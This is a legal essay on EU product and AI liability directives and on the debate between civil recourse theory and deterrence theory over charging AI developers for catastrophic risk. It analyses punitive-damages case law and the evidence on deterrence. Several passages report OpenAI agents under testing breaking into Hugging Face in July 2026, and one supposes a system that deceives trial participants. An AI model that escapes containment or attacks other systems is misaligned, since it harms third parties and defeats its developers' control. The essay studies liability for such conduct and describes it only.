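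At least four of the 27 states have passed their laws. Hungary did so in December 2025, and Reed Smith reports that Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and according to Januschewsky, it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Other states will be late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee endorsed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Austria published a draft in October, but Januschewsky found no government bill before parliament as of 4 December. When Reed Smith surveyed the states in late summer, it found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

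A directive binds governments, not private companies, so delays in passing national laws affect victims. Someone injured in a country that has not yet passed its new law would generally have to sue under the existing one, though the country's courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

### The AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside revised product liability rules. The proposal covered fault-based claims, including those against businesses that use AI rather than make it. It left each country's rules on fault and compensation in place but changed how claimants could prove their case.

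Suppose an employer's AI hiring system rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity. She may be able to show that the employer never supervised the system as the law required, but it would be much harder to show that proper supervision would have changed the result. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk AI system, such as this one, to disclose evidence about it. If the employer refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

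The proposal would also have let the court presume that the employer's fault caused the AI's output, once the applicant had established the fault and shown that it had probably influenced the output. The employer could have rebutted this presumption. The applicant would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her a loss for which national law allows compensation.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying that it foresaw no agreement. It formally withdrew the proposal in October. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) links the decision to the Commission's campaign to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

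The European Parliament returned to the subject on 22 October 2026, and the centrist parties that support Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, disagreed among themselves. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. She argued that people don't call an exploding phone charger innovative but hold its manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety.

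The 2024 directive already treats an AI product that injures someone much like an exploding charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. Her point about testing is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face could not claim under the 2024 directive because it is a company. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

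Kokalari's reply leaves the hiring case unanswered. The AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets authorities fine them, but it does not give the rejected applicant a right to damages. Parts of the Act are also not yet in force, and Kokalari led Parliament's work on a package that delayed one of its core parts.

### How far the directives aim at deterrence

Deterrence is not among the stated aims of the 2024 directive. Its first article names the proper functioning of the internal market and a high level of protection for consumers and other people. The recitals justify several rules, including strict liability, the claimant's burden of proof and the development risk defence, as a "fair apportionment of risk". This principle concerns who should bear a loss, and the European Union uses it to protect manufacturers as well as victims. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products*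 similarly describes the aim since 1985 as a fair balance between consumers and producers. One recital does justify a presumption as an incentive to disclose evidence in court, but not as an incentive to make safer products.

The Commission was more explicit about deterrence in 2022, when its explanatory memorandum for the AI Liability Directive said that effective liability rules give companies an economic reason to comply with safety rules. But the proposal's main aim was to increase trust in AI and encourage its use, and the impact assessment estimated how much it would add to the value of the AI market. The proposal also provided for a later review of whether the EU needed strict liability and compulsory insurance for some AI systems, whereas Weil wants both from the start.

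The 2024 directive will probably deter some carelessness anyway. If disclosure and the presumptions raise victims' chances of recovering damages from one in four to one in two, the developer's expected payment doubles. Polinsky and Shavell would raise the expected payment by increasing the award instead.

The directive's exclusions reduce deterrence. If a faulty update causes €1 million of personal injuries and destroys business records worth €9 million, the developer owes only €1 million under the directive. The development risk defence also weakens the incentive to do safety research. A developer that finds a new way to detect dangerous behaviour may lose the defence for its own products, so it could save money by not doing the research.

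The directives differ most from Weil's proposal on catastrophic risk. In his clinical-trial example, the Product Liability Directive could make the developer pay for the $10 million of harm to participants, but not for the $2 billion of expected harm from a catastrophe that did not happen. The AI Liability Directive would not have changed this, because it dealt only with proof of harm that had occurred.

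If the catastrophe happened, the directive would forbid any cap on the developer's liability, as Weil also wants, but the developer would still be unable to pay. The European Union allows states to use compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, preferably without public money. Such a scheme could help the survivors of a disaster, but it would give developers a reason to prevent one only if their contributions depended on the risks they create.

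## The civil recourse objection and the replies to it

Neither Goldberg nor Zipursky appears to have published anything about Weil's proposal or the European directives. Goldberg has written about libel by chatbots, in a review of an article by the law professor Eugene Volokh. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Volokh quotes him as largely persuaded that AI companies are more exposed to defamation claims than traditional platforms such as Google. But libel is an old tort with an identifiable victim, so the review gives little idea of what Goldberg would think of charging developers for catastrophes. The objection to the AI proposals therefore has to be inferred from Goldberg and Zipursky's work on strict liability, defective products and punitive damages.

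Peter Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* comes closest to making the objection in print. Sie considers patients injured when doctors rely on AI, for example when radiology software misses a tumor. Some scholars would make companies in the supply chain pay without proof of fault. Sie replies that a patient has no tort claim unless she can show that someone breached a duty to her. He proposes a no-fault fund instead, modeled on the U.S. vaccine injury fund. He also thinks fear of liability should not discourage people from building or using medical AI, but a civil recourse theorist could reject that judgment about health policy.

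### Liability without a wrong

Goldberg and Zipursky (2016) defend some strict liability, even though it makes careful people pay and so looks like a mistake if every tort is a wrong. In *The Strict Liability in Fault and the Fault in Strict Liability*, they point out that ordinary torts such as battery, libel and negligence are already strict in one sense, because they set objective standards that people can fail to meet despite trying. A learner driver who does her best but brakes too late has still driven negligently. Only liability for abnormally dangerous activities sometimes involves no wrongdoing at all, and they defend it as a single narrow exception.

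Weil wants to put frontier AI in this category, so Goldberg and Zipursky could argue that AI fits it poorly, but they could hardly argue that his strict liability has no place in tort law. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, quotes their account of the exception as covering people who impose "well-known, well-defined, and substantial risks" on others. Blasting meets that description because the dangers of dynamite are well understood. Weil's argument for strict liability starts from the fact that nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, which suggests that their risk is substantial but not well defined.

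The size of the AI industry is also a problem, though more for civil recourse theory than for Weil's proposal. Calnan quotes Goldberg and Zipursky's earlier remark that this kind of strict liability "sits at the margin of tort law" and so does not undermine their general theory. It would no longer be marginal if AI systems caused a large share of accidents and developers paid for them without fault. Calnan thinks Goldberg and Zipursky already underrate how common strict liability is, and Gregory Keating argues in a reply published by the Fordham Law Review that some strict liability torts do not fit their model of wrongful conduct. Shavell (2018), writing from the deterrence side in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues that strict liability generally controls risk better than negligence does. He would therefore drop the requirement that an activity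 be uncommon, so his rule would still cover dangerous AI once everyone was using it.

The EU's 2024 directive is much easier to reconcile with civil recourse theory, because the claimant must show a defect. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the word "strict" misleading for American product liability, since a seller is liable only if the product was substandard. In their example, a child bites into a nail in a tuna sandwich. The company that canned the tuna may have had excellent quality control, but it had a responsibility not to injure people by selling dangerously defective food. By the same reasoning, the developer of the insulin app wrongs a user when a defect in the app injures her.

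The theory fits less well in countries such as Finland, which exclude the development risk defence and hold developers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered. In 1982, New Jersey's highest court similarly allowed claims for failure to warn of a danger, even assuming the danger was unknowable at the time of sale. It soon narrowed the ruling. Goldberg and Zipursky write that American courts have "perhaps justifiably" retreated from such decisions.

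The withdrawn AI Liability Directive raised even less difficulty, because it kept fault as the basis of every claim. The rejected job applicant, for instance, would have sued the employer for failing to supervise its system.

*Just Strict Liability* offers Weil a different reply, that even careful developers may have done something wrong. It argues that people owe each other human attention. Someone withholds that attention by handing a task that affects others to a thing that cannot notice them, such as dynamite or an algorithm, even if the choice is reasonable and the risk is low. On this view, liability should be strict for driverless cars, because they replace the driver's attention, but negligence is the right rule for drivers who use AI assistance, because they keep control.

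This would give a wrongs-based reason for strict liability across much of AI, but it has implausible implications. On this view, a driverless car that had half as many accidents as its owner would still wrong everyone it hit, while the owner would wrong people only when driving badly. Many people may nevertheless be willing to make careful actors pay. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, by Sanders, Kugler and colleagues, reports four studies of accidents between strangers in which, depending on the situation, a substantial share of participants assigned liability to someone who had not been negligent. This suggests that strict liability is closer to ordinary morality than it might seem, though participants may still have seen a wrong in those cases.

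### Damages for a risk to strangers

Punitive damages are harder to defend. In Weil's clinical-trial example, the company pays $2.01 billion, of which $10 million is for the participants' own injuries. The other $2 billion (99.5%) is for a risk of catastrophe that extends far beyond the trial.

In *A Theory of Punitive Damages*, Zipursky (2005) argues that punitive damages have a private and a public side. A victim can have a "right to be punitive" toward the person who wronged her, and an award that mainly vindicates this right belongs to the civil law of tort. But a court may also be imposing the state's punishment on a defendant who merits deterrence or retribution, and then the Constitution requires closer scrutiny of the amount. A trial participant might well have a right to be punitive if the company knew that its system was deceiving people and let it continue. Weil's formula isn't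 based on that right, since it would give her $20 million even if the company had been careful, and nothing if the system had posed no risk of catastrophe.

The US Supreme Court has dealt with related questions in three cases.

| Case | Compensation | Punitive award | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), a scheme to gain oil and gas royalties | $19,000 | $10 million | The Court upheld the award. The main opinion considered the harm the scheme would have done if it had worked. |
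| *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer's bad faith toward a customer | $1 million | $145 million | The Court rejected the award and said that few awards much above nine times compensation would be constitutional. |
| *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), a smoker's death | $821,000 | $79.5 million | The Court sent the case back. A jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case, but may consider the risk to them in judging how reprehensible its conduct was. |

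*TXO* helps Weil less than it seems to. The justices did take account of harm that never happened, but the Court explained in *Williams* that it had meant potential harm to the plaintiff. If the trillion-dollar catastrophe would have fallen equally on 330 million Americans, each participant's share of the $2 billion in expected harm would be about $6. The ratio in *State Farm* is only a guideline, but a court that followed it would award at most about $90 million in punitive damages, less than a twentieth of what the formula requires. A statute would not remove these limits, since they come from the Constitution.

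Colby (2008), in *Clearing the Smoke from Philip Morris v. Williams*, reads the decision as ending "total harm" punitive damages, which punished a defendant in one victim's case for the harm it had done to all its victims. That reading threatens Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier. Weil's award is more vulnerable because the people it concerns have suffered no injury.

Defenders of deterrence can meet part of the objection by sending the money elsewhere, as Weil has suggested. At the time of *Williams*, Oregon law directed 60% of punitive damages to a fund for crime victims. At that rate, the trial participants would give up $1.2 billion and still receive $8 million each. Encarnacion (2022) defends paying some punitive damages to plaintiffs, but accepts that the part meant purely for deterrence is a windfall that a state may divert. A review of that article in Jotwell, an online law journal,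 notes that economists don't much mind the windfall because it encourages plaintiffs' lawyers to investigate serious wrongdoing.

The legal scholar Catherine Sharkey would also rename the award. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages by Catherine M. Sharkey*, she separates punishment from "societal damages", which compensate for social harm that ordinary damages do not cover. Societal damages suit a case in which a company has injured a thousand people and only one sues, but not a near miss, because a catastrophe that never happened leaves nobody to compensate. Weil's charge is closer to a tax on risk than to societal damages.

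### A jury, a legislature or a regulator

A civil recourse theorist has no reason to oppose a tax on risk, a fine for unsafe testing or a duty to carry insurance, provided that nobody presents it as a victim's redress. The theorist objects to having a jury set the tax in a private lawsuit. Goldberg and Zipursky describe tort law as one part of a constitutional structure in which legislatures and agencies look after the general welfare and may trade one person's interests against another's, whereas a tort suit lets an individual insist that a court attend to hers. The clinical-trial jury would hear from 100 participants and one company and put a price on a risk to everyone. Nobody would speak for the other people at risk, or for those who would lose a useful system if the developer withdrew it.

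The participants would also control the case. If the company offered them $100 million to settle, each would receive $1 million for a $100,000 injury, and many would accept rather than wait for an appeal. The company would avoid paying about 95% of what it owed under the formula. It makes sense to let a victim settle her own claim, but here she would be bargaining away a charge meant to protect the public, which should worry supporters of deterrence just as much.

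If a legislature enacted Weil's plan, much of the objection would disappear. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that statutes can define wrongs, and elected representatives would have decided that developers must pay for catastrophic risk. The legislature could solve the settlement problem by letting a public official collect the catastrophe charge and pay it into a safety fund. The participants would keep their compensation, along with any punitive damages for the way the company treated them. A civil recourse theorist could accept this arrangement, but the charge would be a public levy attached to a private lawsuit, and its supporters would have to explain why the state should wait for an injury before collecting it.

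Rustad thinks the theory shrinks tort law's public role. He recalls Marshall Shapo's 1970 prediction that tort law would become more like public law, checking abuses of private power much as constitutional law checked abuses by government. Goldberg and Zipursky do see public value in tort suits. A person of modest means can make a giant corporation answer to her, and evidence that comes out at trial can embarrass a lax regulator. But these benefits depend on someone having a claim of her own.

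Rustad's criticism is therefore strongest where legislatures do nothing. Ramakrishnan calls present regulation of AI development "anemic" and expects tort law to govern the most advanced systems until that changes. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that existing tort principles can handle many cases involving chatbots and self-driving cars, and that different AI harms will need different rules, some of them from legislatures. None of this puts a price on an uninsurable risk, and if Congress and the states do not set one, a civil recourse theorist has to accept that developers will not pay for that risk.

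### Whether liability changes what companies do

Weil's case also depends on developers taking more care if they expect to pay. The evidence for this is thin, and much of it comes from older industries. In a 1991 study that Goldberg and Zipursky discuss, John Graham examined episodes in car safety, including the Ford Pinto's fuel-tank ruptures, and judged that liability had contributed to most of the improvements. He also looked for a statistical link between the number of deaths and lawsuits over how well cars protected people in crashes. He concluded that liability was one of several forces behind safer design and sometimes brought changes sooner. But he measured liability by counting reported cases in a legal database, which is a crude guide to the liability manufacturers feared.

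George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives of large companies for a study published in 1983. They found that product liability influenced design more than regulation or reputation did, but often gave designers no clear idea of what to change. Two reviews of the research, in 2007 and 2009, reached no firm conclusion about whether product liability makes products safer.

Suits against AI companies have so far produced only suggestive evidence that liability changes developers' behavior. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after parents sued it over their son's suicide. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, barred minors from open-ended conversations with them that November, while it was defending similar suits. Both companies also faced bad publicity, a federal inquiry and proposed legislation, so it is hard to isolate the effect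 of the lawsuits. The suits also concerned deaths that had already occurred, so they provide little evidence of how a developer would respond to a charge for a possible catastrophe.

Juries may also blame the wrong party. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 American mock jurors two accident scenarios each, from a set of four that included a voice-cloning scam and a loss of data. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system, and 36% put some of it on the system. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. If 20% of the fault in a $100,000 case moved from the AI to the victim, she would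 normally recover $20,000 less, and in the few states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, she would get nothing. The company would have less reason to be careful, and the victim would lose redress she was entitled to.

Better evidence would not settle the dispute between deterrence and civil recourse theories. If near-miss awards were found to halve the risk of catastrophe, that would be an excellent reason to charge developers. But a tax with the same effect would be just as good, and the finding would not explain why 100 trial participants should be entitled to $2 billion.

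Deterrence arguments can also support taking claims away from victims. In 2010 Polinsky and Shavell concluded that people injured by widely sold products should probably have no tort claim against the manufacturer, because markets and regulators already encourage safety and lawsuits are expensive. Goldberg and Zipursky answered with the example of a woman whose toaster catches fire and burns her. She would get nothing even if she could prove that the manufacturer had recklessly ignored the danger. A popular chatbot is a widely sold product too, so the same argument could justify denying claims to its users, although Polinsky and Shavell would be more willing to let injured bystanders sue.

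Goldberg and Zipursky think evidence about deterrence matters. They would want an "impressive showing" of added deterrence before extending liability well beyond ordinary ideas of responsibility, and they described the evidence available in 2010 as "modest, at best". They also complain that Polinsky and Shavell demand too much proof to justify keeping existing claims. The two positions are consistent if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to change the law. Weil would find that burden hard to meet because his proposed charge has no precedent.

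### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents closely resembles a real-world near-miss case. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

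To compare the two views, suppose the break-in cost Hugging Face $5 million, nobody else had a compensable loss, and a jury estimated the expected harm from catastrophes involving the same system at $1 billion.

| Possible plaintiff | Civil recourse theory | Deterrence view, using Weil's formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | $5 million if it proves a tort, plus punitive damages if OpenAI treated it recklessly | $5 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages |
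| A platform that the agents could have attacked but did not | Nothing | Nothing, though the $1 billion may include the danger to it |
| California | Damages only for injuries to the state itself, but also any fines or court orders that public law allows | Fines that count toward the $1 billion |

Hugging Face could lose on the civil recourse view even though it is an obvious victim. Trespass to its computers requires intent, and it might not be able to show that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to break in. Negligence is more promising, because a company that tests agents' hacking skills should take care to contain them, but American courts often refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss. A law like the Rhode Island bill would help by treating the agents' conduct as a human's, much as employers are already liable for torts their employees commit at work. Goldberg and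 Zipursky could probably accept that rule more easily than a billion-dollar award for dangers to other people.

On the civil recourse view, California's complaint about danger to the public is a matter for a public official, not for Hugging Face. If the state won and OpenAI paid a $300 million fine for creating the risk of catastrophe, a court following the deterrence view would cut Hugging Face's punitive damages to $700 million so that OpenAI did not pay twice for part of the same risk. On the civil recourse view, OpenAI would still owe Hugging Face $5 million.
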